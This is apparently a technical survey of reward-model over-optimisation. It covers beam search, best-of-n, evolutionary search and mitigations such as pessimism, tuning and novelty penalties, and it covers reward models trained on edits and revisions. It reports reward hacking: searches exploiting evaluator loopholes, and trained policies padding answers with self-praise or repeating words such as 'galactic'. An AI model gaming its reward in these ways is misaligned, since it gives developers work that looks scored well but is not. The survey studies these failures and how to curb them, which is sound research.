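A mathematical solution consists of steps, so a search can discard a bad beginning without paying to finish it. This requires a step-level reward model, often called a process reward model, which scores a partial solution after each step. Beam search uses these scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. Snell and colleagues used the following version in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024):

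1. Sample N first steps.
2. Score each one.
3. Keep the highest-scoring N/M.
4. Sample M next steps from each survivor, which makes N candidates again, and go back to step 2.

The search ended when the solutions were complete or after 40 rounds. Snell and colleagues then added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total.

"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" first trained its reward model on a public set of human labels for the steps of GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-n sampling easily exploited this model, probably because the paper's own policy, a version of Google's PaLM 2, wrote different kinds of solutions. The paper therefore used PaLM 2 to complete each partial solution several times, and trained the reward model to predict how often the completions would be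 correct.

They also tested lookahead search, in which the policy writes up to k further steps before the reward model scores a candidate. Other variants differ in how often the reward model is used. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats beam search, which scores after every step, and best-of-n, which scores only the finished answer, as two ends of one scale.

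### Why repeated selection applies more pressure

Suppose a solution has ten steps. Best-of-16 samples 16 whole solutions and chooses once. A beam search that samples 16 versions of each step and keeps only the best one generates the same amount of text but chooses ten times. Each choice can make a step up to 16 times as likely, so a whole solution can become up to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely. The KL divergence adds up across steps, from 1.8 nats after one choice to 18 after ten. Best-of-n would need about 250 million samples to reach 18 nats.

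Keeping several partial solutions at a time lowers the limit on how much more likely a search can make a particular solution, but the limit is still very high. A beam search that has 256 candidates and keeps the best quarter after each step can make a ten-step solution up to 256 × 4⁹, or about 67 million, times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling. For best-of-256, the limit is 256 times.

Choosing among candidates at every step raises the proxy reward more than choosing among the same number of whole answers. If a solution's score is the sum of ten independent, normally distributed step scores, best-of-16 over whole solutions raises the total by 5.6 standard deviations of a single step score, and best-of-16 at every step raises it by 17.7. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a similar model of additive rewards. In that model, the number of whole answers needed to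 raise the average score per step by a fixed amount grows exponentially with answer length, while the number of samples needed at each step doesn't depend on length.

The reward model's errors also accumulate when it selects each step. Suppose solutions have ten steps, one sampled step in 100 merely restates the problem, and the reward model always scores such steps highest. Choosing the best of 16 complete solutions returns one with three or more of these restatements at most 0.2% of the time, while choosing the best of 16 candidates at every step does so 18% of the time.

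### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search starts with one or more candidate answers, usually programs, and scores them. It then shows the best ones to the language model, asks for an improved version, scores the result, adds it to the pool and repeats. *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026) describes language models in this role as operators for mutation, which alters one program, and crossover, which combines two. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are well-known examples of evolutionary search, and Satori-SWE applies the idea to software repair.

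The limits above do not apply here, because each new prompt changes the distribution of the next candidates. An exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 may take thousands of attempts to find. Once a program that contains it wins and enters the prompt, the model can copy it, so the search has to find it only once.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which used evolutionary search to make computer systems faster, reports solutions that exploited loopholes in the evaluator without solving the problem. These exploits were more frequent and harder to notice when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could only make small edits. The paper therefore recommends restricting edits. If full rewrites are necessary, it suggests first removing any code that the search doesn't need to change.

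These systems usually score a program by running it. *JET* (2026) is designed for tasks where the real evaluator is inaccessible. It evolves a judge, which is a program that calls a language model, on tasks with known outcomes. It then freezes the judge and uses it to guide the rewriting of agent programs on other tasks. This design seems especially exposed to over-optimisation because the judge isn't updated when the search finds ways to exploit it.

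Extra search pressure is not always worth the tokens it uses. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) analyses the logs of earlier runs and finds that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens.

### Experiments in which more search hurt

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, using budgets of 4 to 256 solutions. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind best-of-n. On the easier problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget increased, but best-of-n did not. On moderately hard problems, beam search stayed ahead at every budget, and on the hardest ones neither method achieved much.

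Beam search appears to have exploited the reward model, since some of the solutions it selected ended in repetitive steps with little content and others were only one or two steps long. Lookahead search generally did worst for its budget, and Snell and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that it was the strongest optimiser and so exploited the reward model most. The other is that it used much of its budget on looking ahead. With three steps of lookahead, it could consider only a quarter as many candidates, so its poor result is weak evidence of over-optimisation.

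In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling. They counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was correct. The figures below are for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, with a step-level reward model guiding the beam search.

| Difficulty level | Beam search's lead with 1 finished solution | Beam search's lead with 32 finished solutions |
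|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 points | −11.6 points |
| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search used far more computation because it considered eight candidates at each step for every solution it finished, yet it still lost at 32. When searches guided by another type of scorer failed, 77–89% of the failures occurred because the search had at least one path to a correct answer at some step and discarded all such paths.

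This result differs from that of Snell and colleagues, who found beam search most useful on harder problems, but the two studies measured success differently. Snell and colleagues required each method to choose one answer with the help of the reward model, whereas Yu, Li and Wang gave credit for any correct solution in the set. On hard problems, repeated sampling may often find a correct solution that the reward model then fails to pick. Beam search also loses variety, since all 32 of its solutions may share the same opening steps. The table therefore mainly shows how many good candidates an imperfect scorer discards. Better scoring wouldn't entirely solve this problem. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs examples in which beam search fails even with an error-free scorer, unless its width grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

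The choice of scorer can decide whether search helps. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 reasoning questions in ten subjects. The scorers were a step-level reward model and perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it. At beam width 4, with 16 candidates per step, the reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points for three policies. Perplexity had no effect on Qwen's accuracy and lowered Mistral's by 3.9 points and Llama's by 5.4. The Llama result is uncertain because the two averages behind it have standard errors of 1.3 and 3.4 points.

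Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast by the amount of noise in each scorer. If correct steps are better than incorrect ones by Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, they estimate that search stops helping when the number of candidates exceeds

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

This gives fewer than 3 candidates when Δ equals σ, and 16 when Δ is 2.33 times σ. But the derivation assumes that exactly one candidate is correct no matter how many there are, so every extra candidate is wrong. If each new candidate has the same chance of being correct, independent normal noise can't make extra search harmful, just as it can't for best-of-n. Perplexity's errors could well depend on quality, since a wrong step can be fluent and predictable.

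The problem persists in later reasoning models. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply once the beam size exceeded 2. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B gained nothing from wider beams or got slightly worse.

Search pressure can be even higher when the reward influences every token. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested ARGS, a decoding method that works this way. As the weight on the reward increased, average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as a comparison answer fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at a low enough value prevented this fall by limiting how much any single choice could contribute.

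### Limiting selection by coverage

A search can only select what the policy writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this fact to work out how well any selection method can do with an imperfect reward model. (They are a different team from Huang, Xia and colleagues, who updated a reward model during training.)

Let π₀ be the policy that writes the samples and π\* a better policy that the search tries to match. Coverage is

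C = average of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π\*

C is the χ² divergence of π\* from π₀, plus 1. A low C means good coverage, because π₀ already fairly often writes the answers that π\* favours. If 2% of π₀'s answers are correct and π\* writes only those, in the same proportions as π₀ does, C is 50.

Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from π₀, and R the highest possible reward. Once n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of π\* in average gold reward by at most a constant times

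R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

The first term is the risk that no sample is good enough, and it falls as n grows. The second is the loss from over-optimisation. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so it can raise the reward model's mean squared error by at most a factor of n, and its root-mean-square error by at most √n.

With the best choice of n, the guaranteed limit on best-of-n's shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε is the reward model's error. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than this in general, and that the best guarantee any method can achieve is about ε√C. Cutting ε to an eighth therefore reduces the guaranteed shortfall to about a quarter for best-of-n, but to about an eighth for the best possible method.

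Best-of-n is suboptimal when a few answers are far more likely under π\* than under π₀, which almost never generates them. The average ratio C may still be small, but finding those answers takes many samples, and each extra sample adds another chance of picking an overrated answer. If answers are either right or wrong, the largest ratio is no bigger than the average, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

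Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), with λ set so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the answers in order, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The developer chooses β, and a smaller β means stronger selection. The weights are those of the exact solution with a chi-squared penalty. They rise linearly with the score, so a very high score has less influence than it would under a KL penalty, where the weights rise exponentially. With the right β, the method reaches the ε√C limit up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, its guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

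In Gans's example with β = 0.05, answer C's probability rises only from 2% to 4.7% no matter how many samples the method draws, and the average true value is 0.88. With β = 0.001, C's probability is 42% and the average falls to 0.69. The method therefore prevents over-optimisation caused by drawing too many samples, but a β that is too small can still cause it by making selection too strong.

Huang and colleagues tested their method with four policies and four reward models, drawing up to 8,192 samples per question. With the policy Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while their method raised accuracy by 0.9%. With a stronger reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Their method had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward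 model for this policy, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours their method, because they used the best β for it but did not tune n for best-of-n.

The right β depends on C and ε, which a developer normally doesn't know. The developer would therefore have to try several values of β on questions with known answers, and could tune n for best-of-n on the same questions.

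Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, make a stronger case for best-of-n. They measure success by how often the selected answer beats one from the starting policy, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks two such answers. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can be much worse than the best alternative. Too large an n is still harmful, so they propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M (the top 100 if N = 1,600 and M = 16). However large N is, no answer becomes much more than M times as likely as it was under the starting policy. But M needs tuning just as n did, and they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when developers don't need a method that is safe at any N.

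### Tuning selection to its peak

If developers have to tune something anyway, they can look for the peak directly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of answers with both proxy and gold rewards.
2. Convert each proxy reward to a percentile u between 0 and 1.
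3. Estimate the gold reward at each n by averaging over the sample, with the weight n·u^(n−1) on an answer at percentile u.
4. Find the n at which the slope of this curve is zero, and round it.

The weights can be used to predict the results of best-of-n at many settings from a single set of scored answers, without running it at each one. For soft best-of-n, the algorithm keeps n fixed and tunes the temperature. At the best temperature, proxy percentile and gold reward have zero covariance among the selected answers, so selecting slightly more strongly would no longer help.

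Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds 1 to get n, and runs best-of-n. Its only setting is the average number of samples. Its KL divergence is never more than 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average percentile, so it closely approximates the exact KL-penalised solution.

The search for a zero slope relies on a theorem that gold reward has at most one peak or trough as selection becomes stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose answers are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and above the 99th, and worthless everywhere else. The chance that best-of-n returns a good answer is 41% at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 29% at n = 25 and nearly 100% at n = 1,000. The theorem holds if average gold reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy score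 increases. Otherwise, a developer should look at the whole estimated curve rather than stop at the first flat point.

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and altered the scores so that proxy and gold rewards moved in opposite directions in the top few percent. With the top 5% altered, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on labels from a gold reward model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels. Tuning any of the three methods found a setting near the peak when gold reward rose and then fell, but the best setting was no selection when selecting by the proxy always lowered gold reward.

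The algorithm needs gold rewards for a sample of answers, collected once in advance. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a more expensive reward model or a language-model judge, but tuning can't then correct errors that this model or judge shares with the proxy. The sample also has to include enough answers with very high proxy rewards. At n = 100, half of the selected answers come from the top 0.7%, which is only about seven answers in a random sample of 1,000. Labelling extra answers from the top would make the estimate more reliable.

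In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) calibrate the weights of an ensemble of reward models that guides selection. They report more robustness to reward hacking with no loss of alignment performance.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The methods so far treat two answers with the same score alike, even if one is ordinary and the other very strange. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of strange answers. Their idea comes from curiosity, a technique in reinforcement learning that trains a network to predict features of what a system encounters and rewards the system where the predictions are poor, because poor predictions indicate something new. Caution turns that reward into a penalty:

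1. Sample ordinary answers from the policy.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on those answers.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared error of the prediction.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy reward and return the candidate with the highest result.

They trained the small network on answers to GSM8K questions and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The policy was Llama 3.2 3B, and the scorer was OASST, the weak reward model in the GSM8K result from Huang and colleagues. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at 512.

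| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline and also raised the peak. On the other two tasks, the best method was to ignore the reward model's score and pick the candidate with the most predictable activations. The reward model evidently made the selection worse overall on those tasks, and a penalty only partly corrected for this.

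One of the paper's examples suggests why typical answers did well. A question gives the amount of laundry Sarah does and asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's. Of 1,000 answers, the reward model scored highest a long, orderly solution that took half of David's laundry where it should have taken half of Sarah's. With the caution penalty applied, this answer dropped to 996th. But it also ignored the required answer format, so the penalty may reflect the format rather than the mistake.

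The small network has to predict the reward model's activations accurately for ordinary answers but less accurately for strange ones. Larger networks were more accurate overall but led to slightly worse selection, apparently because they also predicted the activations for strange answers well. Predicting the outputs of a random network instead, a common version of the curiosity technique, worked much less well. The best accuracy with this method on GSM8K at n = 512 was 74.9%, against 81.0% with the reward model's activations.

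Caution needs prompts and sampled answers in advance, but no labels, except perhaps a few to set the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K, results were good over a fairly wide range of penalty strengths. Scoring a candidate takes roughly twice as much compute as with the reward model alone.

The method assumes that overrated answers are unusual, as answer C is in Gans's example. It would do little to reduce sycophancy in a policy that already agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, because the small network would learn to predict agreement along with other ordinary answers. It could also reject an excellent answer because the policy rarely writes anything like it.

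## Reward models trained on drafts and their revisions

Most reward models learn from votes between two answers. Constructed comparisons need no votes because they treat the later version of an edited text or program as the winner. They also help when all of a model's answers are bad, since a vote would only show which answer is less bad, while a revised draft can be better than anything the model would have written.

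### When the later version is not better

The inference that a revision is better than its draft fails when people change a text for some purpose other than improving it. A newspaper editor may cut a paragraph to fit the page, a lawyer may add a disclaimer, and a programmer may remove a feature that the company no longer wants to support. The revision may then answer the original request no better than the draft, or worse.

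If such edits have many unrelated purposes, they mostly add noise, which shrinks the learned score gaps without changing their order much. Edits that share a purpose do more damage. Suppose editors shorten 70% of drafts just to save space and lengthen the other 30%. A reward model given only length would learn to score the shorter version higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

A pair may also reveal who wrote each version. If a language model writes every draft and a person edits it, any mark of human writing identifies the winner in every pair. A reward model that gives such marks 5 extra points already assigns the correct outcome a probability of 99.3%. Each pair has almost no further effect on training, so the reward model learns little more about whether the edits were any good.

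Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) seem to have met this problem when they trained reward models for fiction in *StoryAlign*. Training on human stories paired directly with AI stories converged quickly but gave poor results, which they attribute mainly to the large quality gap and surface differences. Authorship is easy to detect. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written a text. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones.

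A reward model that only recognises who wrote a text is little help in choosing among a policy's answers, since the same AI wrote them all. In reinforcement learning it could do harm, because the policy could earn reward by imitating superficial features of human writing.

### A writing reward from expert edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, trained reward models on 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that language models had drafted and expert writers had edited. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long, with about eight edits each, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10. One draft describes someone waiting in a car during a storm. The editor cut a comparison between the rain and the narrator's heartbeat, among other things, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

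They used 1,000 of these samples for training, in three ways. In pairwise training, the model gets both versions, in either order, and predicts which is better. In scalar training, it gets one paragraph and predicts its score. Combined training uses both tasks. On a new benchmark of 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, pairwise training reached 67.7% accuracy, scalar training 73.4% and combined training 74.3%. These figures are for ModernBERT-Large, a small model that reads text but does not generate it. The best version of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 70.2%. GPT-4o, with no special training, scored 40.9%, worse than guessing, largely because it preferred AI-written paragraphs to those of published authors.

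Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the combined model to select edits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the experts' edits, so that each could find weak phrases in a draft, propose replacements and apply them. The fine-tuned model wrote 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. The researchers discarded any version that scored below its draft, then asked nine professional writers to rank the draft, a randomly chosen remaining version and the highest-scoring version. Three writers ranked each set.

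The highest-scoring edit had a mean rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. It therefore won roughly 70% of its comparisons with the other two. Since the random edit had scored at least as high as the draft, edits chosen without the reward model might have done worse. An individual writer agreed with the reward model 55% of the time when two versions' scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% when they differed by more than 3 points.

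In another test, the researchers applied the experts' edits to a draft one at a time. Each edit raised the median score by 0.2, although the reward model had been trained only on drafts with none or all of the edits. The researchers interpret this as sensitivity to small improvements. But each edit also replaces some of the AI's words with a person's, so a score that measured only how much of the paragraph a person had written would also rise. Human edits that changed the wording without improving it would have been a useful control.

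### How much of the score is authorship?

Chakrabarty and colleagues included Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, in their benchmark. Pangram had no training on quality, but it scored 65.0% when they counted the text it rated more human-looking as the better one.

| Test set | What it compares | Edit-trained model | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published authors' paragraphs and AI versions of them | 99.8% | 100.0% |
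| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP test set | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Well-known authors' paragraphs and students' imitations | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Two AI answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% |

The average counts each dataset equally, although LM Arena has over 13 times as many comparisons as Art or Artifice. If every comparison counts equally, the edit-trained model's accuracy is 70.0% and the detector's is 63.4%.

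The near-perfect result on Synthetic Mirror is almost no evidence that the model can judge quality. Nobody voted on these pairs. The dataset assumes that the published author's paragraph is better, and a detector of AI text gets every pair right. Art or Artifice has a similar problem. Each prompt has one human story and three AI stories, so three of the six possible pairs include the human story (the paper gives the share as a quarter). If experts always preferred the human story, a perfect detector that guessed on the other pairs would score 75%. The edit-trained model's 80.6% is not clearly better, because the dataset has only 72 different pairs.

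The LAMP test set provides better evidence. It contains new drafts from the same collection as the training data, labelled with rankings by professional writers. Every version started as AI text, and here the edit-trained model beat the detector by 16 points. It also scored well above chance on Style Mimic, where people wrote both paragraphs, although those labels are again based on the assumption that the famous author wrote better than the student. Four versions of Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same edits with written explanations of the labels, chose the human paragraph in over 99% of Synthetic Mirror pairs, but three of them chose the famous author in less than 44% of Style Mimic pairs.

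On LM Arena, the edit-trained model did no better than guessing. The labels are noisy because members of the public voted on a wide range of writing, but they contain some signal, since OpenAI's o3 reached 59.6%. Xia and colleagues found a similar weakness in a separate test that involves picking the best of four stories. The edit-trained model chose correctly in 24.0% of 1,133 cases, against 25% for guessing. Language models proposed most of the correct answers and people then checked them, so the test may partly reflect the models' preferences. The test also uses whole stories, while the edit-trained model learned from single paragraphs.

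The reward model probably gets much of its headline accuracy, but not all of it, from telling human writing from AI writing. The ranking experiment is the best evidence that it learned more than this, because AI wrote all the drafts and edits and the writers still tended to prefer the versions with higher scores. The model may have learned to penalise habits typical of AI, such as clichés and needless explanation, which expert readers also dislike. That would make it useful for removing these habits, but it may not recognise other kinds of good writing.

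Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on edited AI text doesn't fully learn to reward better human writing. For a later comparison of authors, they added human writing to the training data. They assigned a score of 10 to each of 100 paragraphs by five award-winning writers, and 7.5 to each of 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and gave language models working from short prompts median scores of 4.8 to 6.6. It generalised to paragraphs outside its training data, but the new training scores depended on who had written each paragraph, so the gap between the scores for people and machines is weak evidence about quality.

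### Stronger optimisation of writing rewards

Best-of-20 has a KL divergence of at most 2.05 nats from the editing model, about the same as accepting only the top eighth of its edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward model, so their results don't show how it would perform under stronger optimisation. The closest experiments in creative writing used reward models trained on preferences between separate pieces.

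Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters to write stories. The proxy reward came from a public model trained on people's preferences between stories, and a separate creative-writing benchmark served as the gold reward. Over 200 training steps, the proxy reward kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's reasoning also changed, although the reward model scored only the stories. The share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

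Their remedy adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a larger language model searches 32 recent outputs for a habit that the reward model seems to score highly. The larger model describes the habit, and a smaller model checks each new output for it and subtracts half a point if the habit is present. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, while proxy reward stayed lower than in the original run.

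Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself, in a separate task where the policy acts as a counsellor. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the losing reply showed at least one habit that the policy had exploited. Adding these to the original 30,000 or so samples did not prevent over-optimisation. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the policy found mostly different exploits. Edits have the same limitation, since an editor can correct only the faults that appear in the draft.

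*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that a policy trained against a scalar writing reward began to append explanations and praise of its own work, which made up 22% of its average response. With a generative reward model and a different training algorithm, the share was under 5%, and responses were about a third shorter. A reward model trained on expert edits might resist such padding, because editors often cut words. But if it learned only that shorter is better, a policy could earn reward by cutting too much.

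Edit-based rewards have worked under reinforcement learning in a narrower task, correcting the grammar of Chinese sentences. Li and Wan (2026), in *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, apply the Bradley-Terry loss to whole sentences and to individual tokens, giving more weight to tokens that an edit changed. Their policy scored 61.29 and 63.08 on two benchmarks after reinforcement learning, and choosing among 16 corrections raised the scores further, to 65.04 and 64.59. Grammar is a favourable case because the edits all have the same purpose and a correction leaves little room for new content.

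### Why a single difference may teach more

A pair that differs in only one respect should make it easier to learn why the winner is better. Take a simple reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, such as length, politeness and the number of factual errors. Each training pair changes the weight of a feature in proportion to

P(wrong outcome) × (feature in winner − feature in loser)

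If a draft and its revision have the same amount of a feature, training on the pair leaves that feature's weight unchanged. Two independently written answers differ in many features, and training changes the weights of all of them even if the labeller cared about only one.

Over many pairs, irrelevant changes tend to cancel out, but never completely. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, exactly one answer has some irrelevant feature. The answer with the feature should win about 500 times, with a standard deviation of 16. If there are thousands of such features, answers with a few of them will probably win 550 times or more by chance, and each of those features will seem to be worth log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points. If most pairs match on most features, this has fewer chances to happen.

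Even when the edits are small, a reward model can still learn a difference that every edit makes, such as the editor's personal style. Small edits also cannot correct a fault that the reward model already has if the relevant feature never differs within a pair. For instance, a reward model that overrates apologies would learn nothing about them from pairs in which both versions apologise equally.

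### Minimal revisions by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this idea with a method called CLAIR. Llama 3 8B answered each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo made small changes to improve the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement. The researchers labelled the revision as preferred over the original. They made 32,000 pairs this way and trained Llama on them directly, without a separate reward model.

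The CLAIR paper compares its method with two other ways of making pairs from the same prompts. In one, GPT-4 Turbo chose between two answers by Llama. In the other, GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer from scratch, which was automatically labelled the winner over Llama's. The paper measures accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, where Llama scored 41.45% before training. The contrastive training used explicitly raises the probability of winners and lowers that of losers.

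| Training pairs | Token overlap within pairs | Contrastive training, best checkpoint | Contrastive training, average checkpoint | Imitating winners only, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and GPT-4's revision of it | 43% | +7.65 points | +2.93 | +0.95 |
| Two Llama answers, with GPT-4's vote | 39% | +4.65 | +0.02 | +0.65 |
| Llama's answer and a separate GPT-4 answer | 24% | −1.70 | −2.72 | +2.45 |

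The first and last rows make the most useful comparison. In both, GPT-4 wrote or rewrote all the winners and Llama wrote all the losers, so authorship was a possible cue. Yet contrastive training helped with the revisions and did harm with the separate answers. The separate answers were the better ones to imitate, and did harm only when training contrasted them with Llama's answers, which is what one would expect if training had exploited irrelevant differences. The experiment can't distinguish this from another possible explanation, that separate GPT-4 answers are further from anything Llama would write, which may make contrastive training less stable.

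The result also depends on the training method and the benchmark. With ordinary DPO, the same revisions raised the score by only 0.55 points at the best checkpoint and lowered it by 1.68 on average. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, GPT-4's votes gave the largest gain (7.6 points, against 5.1 for revisions). D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on irrelevant differences may also be easier to over-optimise, but they did not test this.

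### Chains of small edits

When a stronger model writes the revisions, a reward model can still learn to reward that model's style. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, reduce this problem by having the same model write both the draft and the revision, while people only mark what is wrong.

Llama 3.1 8B answered demanding questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and gave their reasons, using a checklist with entries such as "too wordy" and "off-topic". Llama then rewrote the answer step by step, addressing one disliked passage at a time. If an edit-distance check found scattered changes or several edits in one step, Llama generated the sequence again. This produced 277 chains with 1,303 steps, and each step gives a pair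 in which the later version is treated as the better one. Annotating two answers took 455 seconds on average, only slightly longer than the 419 seconds for a simple vote between them.

The researchers trained Llama on several kinds of pairs and asked people to compare the resulting models' answers. The scores are Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
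|---|---|---|
| Two answers, with a human vote | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and its full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Adjacent steps, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Adjacent steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The model trained on all the steps would beat the one trained on votes in about 73% of comparisons. This is good evidence that revisions were more useful for training than votes, for nearly the same human effort.

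The results are much weaker evidence that reward models learn more from small differences than from large ones. With 277 pairs each, adjacent steps led full rewrites by only 8 points, and the full set of steps led by 22, but neither lead was statistically significant. An automatic judge ranked full rewrites slightly above the 277-pair sample of steps. Pairs with only the first edit did worse than full rewrites, even though they differ in fewer respects, perhaps because they contain too little improvement or variety.

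CH-Wang and colleagues also question whether every step improves the answer. Partway through a chain, Llama has rewritten some passages and not others, so the answer may be inconsistent in style or aims. That version could be worse than the one before it, even though the finished rewrite is better than both. Nearly identical pairs are also hard to train on. Ordinary DPO sometimes caused the model's output to break down completely, so the researchers used a more controlled objective.

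### Code before and after a commit

Programmers record their changes as commits, which store the code before and after each change, usually with a short message about its purpose. Public repositories hold enormous numbers of commits, including some that improve qualities votes and tests rarely measure, such as readability. But many commits add features, rename things or mix several tasks, so most of the effort goes into filtering them.

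*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeFavor, which uses a language model to turn commits into preference pairs. Llama 3 70B explains the change in each commit and filters out changes that aren't meaningful. For the rest, it writes a matching instruction and rephrases both versions to bring out the difference. This process discarded 8.1% of 22,469 Python commits and turned the rest into 20,641 pairs. Because the same model rephrases both versions, the original programmers' styles largely disappear. However, it does so with the preferred version already identified, so it may exaggerate the difference or add new clues.

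CodeFavor's second source of pairs uses code written by language models instead of commits. Llama 3 8B attempts a programming task, and Llama 3 70B reviews the code and revises it if it finds a significant problem. The larger model revised 82.1% of more than 50,000 attempts. The researchers removed comments from this code because a language model's comments can make faulty code sound correct. This also removes one obvious clue to which model wrote the code, though the larger model's coding style remains.

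The CodeFavor models were tested on 1,364 pairs, with the better version decided by program tests, counts of processor instructions, a security analyser or developers' votes. CodeFavor raised accuracy by up to 28.8% and allowed models to match the performance of models with six to nine times as many parameters. Developers judging the same kinds of pairs were more accurate than the models on correctness but less accurate on speed and security. They needed 23.4 person-minutes per pair, which is why a source of labels that takes less human time is attractive.

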